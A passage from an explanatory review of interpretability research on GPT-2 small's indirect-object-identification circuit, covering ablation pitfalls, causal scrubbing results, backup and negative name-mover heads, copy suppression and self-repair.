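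Every head changed the score by at least 1% for some choice of K, and the authors concluded that the circuit contains no irrelevant heads. The range is wide:

- Duplicate token head 0.1 has the largest effect, at 1.30 (37%).
- Head 0.10, the "fuzzy" duplicate token head, comes to 1.06 (30%). This is more than twice the effect of head 3.0, whose attention pattern is much cleaner.
- The most important name mover, 9.9, has an effect of just 0.36 (10%), since the other name movers and the backups remain in the circuit when it goes.
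- Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 have the smallest effects, at 0.04 each (1%).

This test is lenient because each head needs only one favourable K, which the researcher chooses, and because the formula ignores the direction of the change. With 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passes, even though the circuit does better without it in this case.

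For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the effect of 0.04 appeared only after removing the name movers and negative heads had already lowered the circuit's score to 0.45. It's hard to say that an account of how GPT-2 small normally does the task needs these two heads. The authors note that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

### An early mistake with averages

All these scores depend on the values that replace the ablated heads. In an early version of the work, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over IOI prompts from the same template. Ablating the induction and duplicate token heads then had little effect, which suggested that these heads hardly mattered.

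The averages used for ablation still contained the signal that some name is repeated, so the "ablated" heads still supplied much of the information that the later heads needed. If the averages were computed separately for ABBA and BABA prompts, they would also have contained the position of the first "John", which is the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on.

With averages over ABC prompts instead, removing the three duplicate token heads cuts the circuit's score from 2.62 to 0.60, and removing the four induction heads cuts it to 0.97. These two of the seven classes had looked almost unnecessary because of the prompts used for the earlier averages.

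The researchers caught this mistake because they already had reason to think these heads mattered. In a less familiar circuit, the same result could easily have led someone to leave the heads out.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues list several parts of the model that they did not understand, the largest being the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm to performance on the task. Removing the first made the model prefer "John" on average, which is about as bad as removing the other eleven together (a logit difference of −1.1).

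The first MLP probably matters because later heads read the names after it has transformed them. The authors also used the model's internal state after this MLP when they tested whether the name movers copy names. The result for the other eleven MLPs is harder to interpret. They may back each other up, like the chains in the toy model, or each may contribute a little. Replacing so many components at once may also disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with names.

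The completeness test can't show whether the circuit explains the whole computation, because it leaves every MLP running on both sides of the comparison. A circuit of attention heads could pass the test perfectly and still leave a large part of the computation unexplained.

The second gap is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. This makes the effect of one head's output depend on the size of everything else in the stream, so removing a head can change the effect of the others. When the authors measured how strongly a head raises the score of the name it attends to, they left out the final layer normalisation, just before the logits. They tried approximating it, but the methods were complicated and gave similar correlations.

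A third gap is how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John", which they attend to from the end of the sentence. The induction and duplicate token heads affect their keys, which is part of the explanation. But the researchers used path patching and found no head with a significant direct effect on their queries. They suspected that many components each contribute a little to this attention pattern. Patching one head at a time is a poor way to detect many small effects.

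They also skipped some checks for lack of time. They did not examine whether the duplicate token heads' query and key matrices match identical tokens, or whether their output matrices copy information about position. They did not confirm the induction heads' mechanism in the weights either. The evidence for what these heads do therefore comes only from attention patterns and patching experiments.

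The circuit describes an average over 15 templates. The standard deviation of the logit difference was roughly 1.4, about 40% of the mean, and the researchers had no good explanation for so much variation. They thought it likely that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that the published circuit is the one most active across all of them. The meaning of the words could also matter. If Elizabeth gives someone a bone, the recipient might be a dog, while a kiss suggests a person. None of the roles described for the 26 heads takes into account the object being given.

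### Prompts that repeat the indirect object

An explanation of a model should also help us predict its behavior on new inputs. According to the three-step algorithm, GPT-2 small finds the answer by dropping any name that occurs more than once. Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating Mary's name too could cause errors, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two people are introduced and before John gives the gift.

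The extra sentence might have caused trouble just by making the prompt longer. To check this, they built control prompts in which the extra sentence is about John, so that John is named three times and Mary once.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | S scores above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| extra sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
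| extra sentence about the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

As predicted, a second mention of Mary made the model prefer the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, about 33 times as often as usual, while an extra mention of John did not hurt performance. The second mention of Mary lowered the probability of "Mary" as the next word, as we would expect if the model avoids repeated names rather than favoring them.

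The model still preferred "Mary" on more than three quarters of these prompts. The three-step algorithm can't explain this, because it drops every repeated name and so has none left to output. The mean logit difference was 1.23, or odds of about 3.4 to 1 in Mary's favour, so the model must have another way to tell the two names apart. Later prompts that repeated the indirect object inside a place name, such as "Mary Park", lowered the logit difference much less.

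Wang and colleagues looked briefly inside the model and found that, on the confusing prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Ordinary IOI and ABC prompts contain no second "Mary", so the original analysis could not have revealed this behaviour. The researchers concede that they don't fully understand the mechanism, and that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit. Even so, knowing the circuit made the prompts quick to find, and one of the researchers thought of them in about an hour.

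### Peer review

The paper was already under review at ICLR when its authors made it public on 1 November 2022. That version predates the reviewers' comments, since ICLR's *Dates and Deadlines* lists the release of reviews on 5 November and decisions on 21 January 2023. ICLR allowed authors to upload revised papers until 18 November.

One of the critical reviewers objected to how the authors defined the task. The November text describes it as "to predict the final token in the sentence to be the IO", which sounds as if the model has to produce "Mary". The experiments measure only whether "Mary" scores higher than "John", and the authors made this clear only near the end of the review. The reviewer also questioned the use of an average logit difference, in which errors on separate prompts can cancel.

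The conference's programme chairs found the discussion of limitations too thin and some claims overstated or poorly supported. They asked the authors to justify or soften those claims, and the authors toned down several strong claims in response.

Wang and colleagues had dropped at least one such claim before the reviews came out. They wrote in their workshop abstract that IOI "requires logical reasoning". The phrase is not in the November abstract, but it is still in the abstract on ICLR's page for the paper.

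## Causal scrubbing recovers half of the effect or less

The completeness test removes whole heads, so it can't show whether information travels between them along the routes in the circuit diagram. A team at Redwood Research, inspired by the IOI work, developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which also checks the routes. Alexandre Variengien, the second author of the IOI paper, then applied it to the circuit. One version of the test preserved 50% of the model's logit difference and another preserved 22%, compared with the 87% reported in the paper.

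### How causal scrubbing works

Researchers usually design an ablation by hand for each claim they want to check. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues object that such ablations mostly show which components matter and reveal little about the information in them. Their method derives the ablations from the hypothesis. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the central idea is that a hypothesis about a network defines which activations we can resample without affecting the network's behaviour.

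A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the model's actual computation. Its last node is the measure we want to explain, such as the logit difference.
- I is a smaller graph of the proposed explanation. Its nodes are quantities a person can understand, such as "where the repeated name first occurred".
- c is a map that assigns each node of I to a node of G.

Every edge in I must have a counterpart in G, and any part of G with no counterpart in I counts as unimportant. The map specifies which component carries a quantity but not how the component encodes it. This suits the IOI circuit because we can test the claim that a head passes on a position signal without knowing which vectors encode that signal.

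In an ordinary run, every component works on the same prompt. Causal scrubbing unfolds G into a tree in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the prompt. Different paths can then receive different prompts, as in the two-block network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The algorithm chooses the prompts by working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference prompt at random from the dataset and begin at the output node.
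2. For each important input to the current node, draw a new prompt that gives the corresponding quantity in I the same value as the reference prompt does. Use the new prompt as the reference for everything further back on that branch.
3. For the unimportant inputs to the current node, draw any prompt from the dataset. All the unimportant inputs to one node share this prompt.
4. When every branch has reached the input, run the whole tree forwards and record the result.
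5. Repeat with many reference prompts and take the average.

If the hypothesis is true, these swaps should leave the model's average score unchanged. Chan and colleagues make all the permitted swaps at once to test a hypothesis under as much randomisation as it allows.

Causal scrubbing uses activations from other prompts, rather than zeros or averages, because its developers think "this part doesn't matter" should mean that nothing specific to the current prompt in a head's output helps with the task. The model may well still need that output to look normal. Substituting the head's output from a random prompt tests the claim directly.

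To express the result as a percentage, Chan and colleagues compare three values of the loss, a measure of error:

percentage recovered = 100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the prompts. A hypothesis that explains nothing scores about 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, though values outside that range are possible. The calculation is simpler for IOI because a model with no information about which name is right would have an average logit difference of about zero. The percentage is therefore the scrubbed logit difference divided by the normal one.

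### One path through the Mary and John sentence

The IOI circuit contains a path from duplicate token head 3.0, at the second "John", through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, both at the final "to", where it acts on the name mover's query. In simplified form, with a separate prompt for each route, the query is

query of 9.9 = 8.6( 3.0(x₁) + rest(x₂) ) + rest(x₃).

Head 3.0 runs on the prompt x₁. The prompt x₂ supplies the rest of what head 8.6 reads at the second "John", and x₃ supplies the rest of the name mover's query.

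Suppose we claim that this one path is all that matters for the query. We keep the Mary and John sentence as x₁ and replace x₂ and x₃ with random prompts, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". Working backwards from the prediction, the procedure is as follows:

- At head 9.9, keep the output of head 8.6 in the query. Take the rest of the query from the Alice and Bob sentence.
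- At head 8.6, keep what head 3.0 wrote at the second "John". Take what other components wrote there from a random prompt.
- At head 3.0, keep both occurrences of "John", since the head compares them. This branch has now reached the input.

The name mover's keys and values at "Mary" and "John" also come from the original sentence, so that it can still copy those names. A test of the whole circuit keeps all of its paths in the same way, including those through the other S-inhibition and induction heads.

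Head 3.0 can also affect the name mover directly. If head 9.9 attends to the second "John", it can read what head 3.0 wrote there, bypassing head 8.6. The circuit diagram has no arrow for this route, so causal scrubbing gives it a random prompt. In a single run, one copy of head 3.0 may therefore process a prompt about Mary and John while another processes one about Alice and Bob. Ablating whole heads can't separate the two routes.

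So far the example has tested only which routes matter. We could also claim that head 3.0 passes on the position where the repeated name first occurred and nothing about the name. We could then use the Alice and Bob sentence as x₁ too, because its "Bob" is in the same position as "John" in the original. Wang and colleagues had made a swap of this kind for the duplicate token and induction heads, with little effect on the logit difference. Causal scrubbing would combine this swap with every other swap the hypothesis permits.

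### Variengien's two tests

Variengien reported the tests in a comment under the IOI authors' companion post on LessWrong, an online forum. The comment most likely dates from the winter of 2022–23. The forum's newest-to-oldest list, *All of Alexandre Variengien's Comments + Replies*, places it below a comment about findings from REMIX, a Redwood research programme planned for January 2023.

In Variengien's tests, paths in the circuit received the original prompt, and all other paths received a prompt from the same template with random names for the subject and indirect object. Redwood's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a similar set-up to study a two-layer model without MLPs. Because every circuit path kept its original prompt, Variengien's tests check only the paths, not what information the heads send along them.

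In one test, which we'll call the MLP test, Variengien let information pass through any MLP on the circuit's paths. Only the circuit's attention heads kept their original input, and only at the token positions and through the queries, keys and values in the diagram. This is the fairer test of the published claim, since Wang and colleagues had left the MLPs running and had not explained them.

The direct test was stricter inside the circuit. There it preserved only direct connections from head to head and scrubbed the routes that pass through an MLP on the way. It was looser at the circuit's edges, because Variengien allowed every route, through any head or MLP, from the input to:

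- the queries of the S-inhibition heads at the final "to";
- the queries of the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John";
- the keys and values of the duplicate token heads at the first mentions of both names;
- the values of the previous token heads at those same two positions.

The name movers' keys and values came from the first MLP at the two names, and all routes from the input to that MLP were open. The routes to the S-inhibition queries were also open. Wang and colleagues could not find which heads produce those queries, so the direct test doesn't penalise the circuit for that gap.

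| | MLP test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between circuit heads | direct or through MLPs | direct only |
| Other heads allowed near the input | no | yes, for the inputs listed above |
| Mean logit difference | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original | 50% | 22% |
| Odds of "Mary" over "John" at the mean | 6.4 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

The percentages imply an original logit difference of about 3.7 on these prompts, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. In both tests the scrubbed model still gives "Mary" the higher logit on average, so the circuit's paths carry information about the answer, but the logit difference is much smaller than in the original model.

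The lower score in the direct test suggests that MLPs between the circuit's heads contribute substantially to the effect. The drop from 50% to 22% probably understates their contribution, since the extra routes near the input should have raised the score.

### How precise the percentages are

Variengien wrote the result of the MLP test as 1.854 ± 2.127, which at first sight seems compatible with no effect at all. But the 2.127 is a standard deviation across prompts, which describes how much individual results vary. The uncertainty of the mean is much smaller. With 100 prompts, its standard error is

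2.127 / √100 ≈ 0.21.

A rough 95% interval for the mean is 1.43 to 2.28, or about 39% to 61% of the original logit difference. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 50% and 87%.

The comment gives a standard deviation of 2.127 for both the MLP test and the direct test, but it also gives the spread as 57% of the original score in the MLP test and 64% in the direct test. The original score is the same in both tests, so these percentages can't both correspond to 2.127. One of the figures is probably a mistake, so the spread in the direct test is uncertain.

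The standard deviation in the MLP test is about twice that of the intact model, which Variengien found to be around 30% of the intact model's mean. If the scrubbed scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 19% of them would be below zero, meaning that the scrubbed model prefers "John". The intact model makes this mistake on 0.7% of prompts. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small, but did not test this. The random replacement prompts would also add to the variation, because some probably do more damage than others.

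### Why the score fell from 87%

According to Variengien, the result differs from the published faithfulness score of 87% because that score came from replacing the outputs of excluded heads with averages, which does less damage here than replacing them with activations from another prompt.

Causal scrubbing also selects paths, whereas the faithfulness test selects heads. The faithfulness test therefore lets a name mover read the induction heads' output directly, although the diagram has no such connection.

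Variengien changed both the routes and the replacement prompts at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop each one caused. This affects how we interpret the 50%, because a loss caused by the missing routes would show that the diagram is incomplete, while some of the damage from replacement prompts could be what Li and Janson call spoofing, the harm done by inserting false information.

The MLP test was lenient in one respect. Its replacement prompts had a subject and an indirect object, so they still repeated a name, unlike ABC prompts. The test could miss a head outside the circuit that signals only the repetition, a problem similar to the early mistake with averages in the IOI paper. The position signal could also survive if the replacement prompts kept the names in the same order, but Variengien does not say whether they did.

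Variengien seems to have used one replacement prompt for all the excluded paths in a run, which is also a lenient choice. Chan and colleagues point out that drawing a separate prompt for each unimportant part makes a hypothesis more specific, because it permits more swaps. A stricter version of the test might well have given a lower score.

### A worse explanation than thought, or an incomplete one

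Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, though the results were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small gets a high logit difference on IOI. Many more paths matter, but nobody had a good way to describe them briefly.

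In a later review of the IOI paper, Lawrence Chan, first author of the causal scrubbing write-up, took Variengien's results to suggest that the circuit is "importantly incomplete". Chan added that the authors could not have known this when they ran their experiments, because causal scrubbing did not exist yet. Chan thought highly of much of the work and had helped the authors respond to their peer reviewers.

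The two judgements differ more in tone than in substance. Variengien accepts that many other paths matter, which means the circuit is incomplete. The results are consistent with the narrower claim that the 26 heads include important parts of the mechanism. But they are evidence against the diagram being a nearly full account of how information reaches the answer, which a reader might infer from a score of 87%.

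### Whether the test sets the bar too high

One researcher who welcomed causal scrubbing when it came out also worried that it might be too strict a test of whether something is a circuit. A transformer has an enormous number of paths, and many small contributions could add up. Scrubbing all the minor paths together could seriously hurt the model's performance even if the hypothesis correctly identified every path that matters much by itself.

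Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI paper and causal scrubbing, rejected this objection in a 2023 comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 et al., 2023). Shlegeris proposed thinking of the method as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If certain activations don't matter, as a hypothesis may claim, then swapping them shouldn't change the average result, so a change means that something in the claim is wrong.

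This is a good reply when the claim is exact. But researchers often make a weaker claim, such as that these are the main paths and the rest matter less. Causal scrubbing has no threshold for testing this weaker claim, and Shlegeris admitted he was still unsure how bad a middling score is. A score of 50% contradicts the claim that the other paths are irrelevant, but it is hard to say what it implies for the claim that the circuit's paths are the main ones.

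Even a high percentage can be misleading. Chan gives the example of a language model with a loss of 2.1, on a task where random performance gives 10. An explanation that achieves a loss of 2.6 recovers

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 93.7%

of the loss. That sounds nearly complete, but a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6. The missing 6.3% could then include everything that makes the larger model better than the smaller one, which may be what we wanted to understand.

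### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can also score wrong hypotheses too highly, although it worked as intended in one simple case. Scheurer and colleagues tested it on small artificial programs for which they knew the correct explanation. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for random answers, and the error grew as more of the hypothesis was wrong.

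They then constructed failures. In one example the right answer is the sum of a list whose last number is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. The program computes the sum correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. Now take the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing replaces that number at random, with these results:

| Change to the last number | How often | Error |
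|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Random answers have an error of 6, so the program is far better than chance and the perfect score looks meaningful. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. It is more likely when the model performs poorly, because the swaps can then correct some of its errors while introducing others.

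Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at each input separately, which would have exposed the problem. Chan and colleagues had deliberately used averages because, if part of a model's behaviour is noise, a hypothesis would have to explain that noise to pass a test on individual inputs, even when the noise is irrelevant to why the model does well. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one critic replied that a component with no net effect on the test data might still matter on other data, so an explanation shouldn't ignore it. As another remedy, Shlegeris suggested searching for the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of making all of them.

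Cancellation is a weaker objection to Variengien's results than it would be to a high score. It could mean that disagreements on individual prompts are larger than the 50% score shows, but it gives no reason to think the circuit is better than that score.

Causal scrubbing also doesn't test how a component computes its output unless the hypothesis includes the intermediate steps as separate nodes. If a hypothesis describes part of a model as a single step that sorts a list, for example, the method can't show which sorting algorithm that part uses, because every correct algorithm gives the same output. Variengien's tests included the circuit's heads and connections but none of the quantities that the heads supposedly compute. Even a score of 100% would therefore not have shown whether GPT-2 small finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other.

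## Backup and negative heads: why removing a part misleads

The tests so far all remove or replace part of the model and treat the change in the logit difference as a measure of what that part contributed. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by 5%, which is hard to interpret as a measure of what the three heads contributed.

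The researchers then repeated path patching after removing the three heads. Heads that had contributed only slightly became the main contributors. Both negative name movers pushed the output away from "Mary" less strongly than before, and 10.7 began to push it towards "Mary".

### The eight backup heads

Some of the heads that supported "Mary" after the knockout were S-inhibition heads. The eight others that passed the arbitrary 2% threshold became the backup name movers, and they don't all behave alike:

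- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 have attention patterns and outputs much like those of the name movers.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both names.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the score of "John".
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing "negatively", which could mean the same thing on a scale where positive values favour "Mary".

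They observed these patterns in the intact model. Only the first four heads do what the name "backup name mover" suggests.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the knockout. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so these two receive nothing from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. Their outputs are the same with or without the name movers, so they don't take over the name movers' role. Their measured effect on the logits can still change, because the MLPs and normalisation steps after them do respond to the knockout.

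### How compensation hides a contribution

A head's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the logit difference. If later heads change when we remove it, the fall in the logit difference will not equal that contribution. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Direct contribution from | Intact model | Name movers removed | Backups removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
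| Backup heads | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The name movers contribute 3.0, but removing them lowers the total by only 1.0, because the backups then add 1.0 more than before and the negative heads subtract 1.0 less. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the contribution of the removed part minus the drop that removal causes, here 2.0.

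Ablation also makes the backups look unimportant, since removing them alone reduces performance by only 0.5. Removing both groups reduces it by 2.5, more than the 1.5 we would get by adding the separate reductions, so a researcher who tests one group at a time would underestimate the importance of both.

Real measurements show the same pattern. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) found that on one template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the joint damage was 1.9 times the sum.

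Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when they removed the name movers, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response protects the answer.

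The effect of ablating the name movers varies with the prompts and the type of ablation. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the logit difference fell by 11%, about twice the 2022 figure. In *MURANO* (2026), a paper about software for reproducing such experiments, mean ablation of the three name movers slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. Ablation alone would suggest that these heads have no role in producing the answer, even though they write it.

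### Copy suppression

The negative name movers looked strange in 2022 because they lower the score of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the stronger one, 10.7, by studying what it does on ordinary text. On the Mary and John sentence, their account has three steps:

1. Name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary" at the end of the sentence.
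2. Head 10.7 receives this prediction in its query and attends to the earlier "Mary".
3. It lowers the score of the name it attends to.

Head 10.7 suppresses the copying of other words as well as names. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. Copying a recent word is often a mistake in ordinary text, so suppressing it improves the model's predictions overall. The head looks harmful on IOI prompts because copying is correct in all of them.

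McDougall and colleagues found evidence for these steps in the head's weights. They simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token and compared it with every token's key. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's key was the best match.

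To estimate how much of 10.7's behaviour copy suppression covers, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only output that lowered the attended token's score. They then computed

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated),

where D measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text.

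The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. When the researchers instead used the size of the change in the model's loss on each token, the share was 45%. The same procedure also gave more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, although 10.7 scored highest. Copy suppression is well supported as the main role of 10.7, but the 76.9% would be stronger evidence for it if heads with other roles scored near zero.

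#### How suppression produces self-repair

If we remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before layer 10. Head 10.7 then has less to suppress, so it attends less to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit by less. This restores part of the lost logit difference without any head taking over the name movers' role.

McDougall and colleagues measured this repair on IOI. For each component after the name movers, they divided the change in its direct contribution by the total change across all these components. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair. This is a share of the repair on one narrow task, so it isn't comparable with the 76.9%, which describes one head's behaviour on general text.

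Erramilli tested four sentence frames in both name orders and also found a large role for the negative heads. Removing both negative heads from the intact model raised the logit difference by 2.270. With the name movers already removed, the rise works out to only 0.440, so the negative heads' opposing effect is about four fifths smaller. In this experiment, the name movers interacted more strongly with the negative heads (1.83) than with the backup heads (about 1.1).

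The negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a word, less of the prediction remains for 11.10 to suppress in the next layer. Ablating 10.7 leaves more of the prediction, so 11.10 suppresses more. A researcher who removes only one of the two will underestimate that head's effect, just as with the name movers.

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that head 10.7's negative contribution became positive when they removed the name movers. Copy suppression doesn't fully explain this, because losing the prediction it suppresses should only bring the head's contribution up towards zero. Without the name movers, the head may attend more to "John" and lower that name's score instead.

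### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A model that has to predict well with parts missing might learn more than one way to do the same job.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a known fact, such as which sport a person played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution in response. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

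This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, which makes dropout a poor general explanation. McGrath and colleagues go further and say that it disproves the dropout hypothesis. But dropout could still have influenced the backups in GPT-2 small, since they studied a different model and task and ablated parts of a different size. A direct test would compare versions of GPT-2 small trained with and without dropout.

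Copy suppression doesn't require dropout either. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open language models also trained without dropout.

If dropout isn't the cause, it is puzzling that a model is robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which gives networks with spare capacity an advantage. They present no evidence for this "natural dropout".

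### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in several families of models, removing single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found it for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. When the same head was removed, later components could restore almost none of its lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

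Some of it comes from a side effect of normalisation. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later components to respond, the change in the right token's logit is

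Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation has hidden more than half of the loss, although no part of the model has replaced the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Normalisation probably matters less for the name movers, because it can only enlarge the logit difference that remains after a removal. In the invented example above, 0.5 would remain if no other heads responded, and enlarging that by 10% would restore just 0.05. Gong and colleagues checked this on IOI by fixing all the divisors at their normal values. The backups still showed about 80% of the growth in importance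 that they had shown when the divisors could change.

Rushing and Nanda also found that small groups of neurons in later MLPs work much like copy suppression. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's score and a neuron that depends on the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons do this on different texts. In one small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

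The same paper weakens the idea that backup heads act only when other heads are removed, because some of them move names on ordinary text while the model is intact. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads in successive layers can do the same job, and that later heads mostly don't do it once an earlier one has. "Backup" would then describe a head's role on IOI prompts, where the name movers act first. But this explanation can't cover every head, since previous token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

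### Self-repair as a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the heads that seem to compensate already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and this opposition disappears when an ablation removes what they oppose.

An ordinary ablation can't test this well because it compares only two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the name movers' signal gradually. They paired each IOI prompt with a copy in which the two names are exchanged, so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". They then moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values towards their values on the paired prompt:

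- At λ = 1, the outputs are normal and favour "Mary".
- At λ = 0, they are halfway between the two prompts and favour neither name.
- At λ = −1, they are the outputs from the paired prompt and favour "John".

At each setting, they measured a later head's contribution E by replacing its output with its output on the paired prompt, where the name movers had been altered to match, and recording how far the logit difference fell. Their rule is that this contribution follows a straight line:

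E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the name movers' signal, and γ measures how strongly the rest depends on it. A head with a negative γ is a counterweight. Head 10.7 has a γ of −0.89, so the name movers' signal lowers its contribution by 0.89 in the intact model. This reduction disappears at λ = 0 and becomes an increase of 0.89 at λ = −1.

If a head switched on only after the name movers failed, its line would be flat near λ = 1 and rise at some lower λ. The counterweight account predicts a steady slope starting at λ = 1. It also predicts no slope for heads that come before the name movers, because the signal can't reach them.

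The researchers tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, with 300 pairs of prompts at each setting. Seven followed the rule, all with a negative γ:

| Head | Behaviour described in 2022 | γ | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup, favours "John" | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup, copies both names | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | not in the circuit | −0.058 | yes |
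| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | backup, copies both names | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup, like a name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup, like a name mover | −0.012 | no, flat |
| 10.1 | backup, like a name mover | −0.004 | no, flat |

Ahmad and colleagues label 11.6 a backup head, but it is not one of the eight backup heads identified in 2022. They leave out 9.0 and 9.7 because these heads are in the same layer as the altered name movers.

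The one curved response, from head 11.10, has a convincing explanation. This head depends on the name movers largely through 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. As predicted, none of the earlier heads met the criteria for the rule.

The account fits head 10.7 very well, as copy suppression would predict, but it is much less convincing for the backups. The three tested heads that most resemble name movers have the smallest slopes in the table, and two of those slopes are flat. These heads are the best candidates for taking over the name movers' job, yet the rule explains almost none of their behavior.

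The experiment's design may partly explain this. Halfway between the two prompts, the name movers' output is a mixture of "Mary" and "John", whereas the 2022 ablation replaced it with an average over many other names. A backup head that responds when neither name has been copied might therefore stay inactive in the new experiment but become active in the old one.

It is also less certain that the relationship is linear than that the slopes are negative. The line predicted the researchers' test points at λ = ½ and λ = −½ well, but a smooth curve could too. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer met the criteria, while one earlier head, 8.10, did. With a different way of calculating the slopes, all ten later heads met the criteria.

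### What the backup heads respond to

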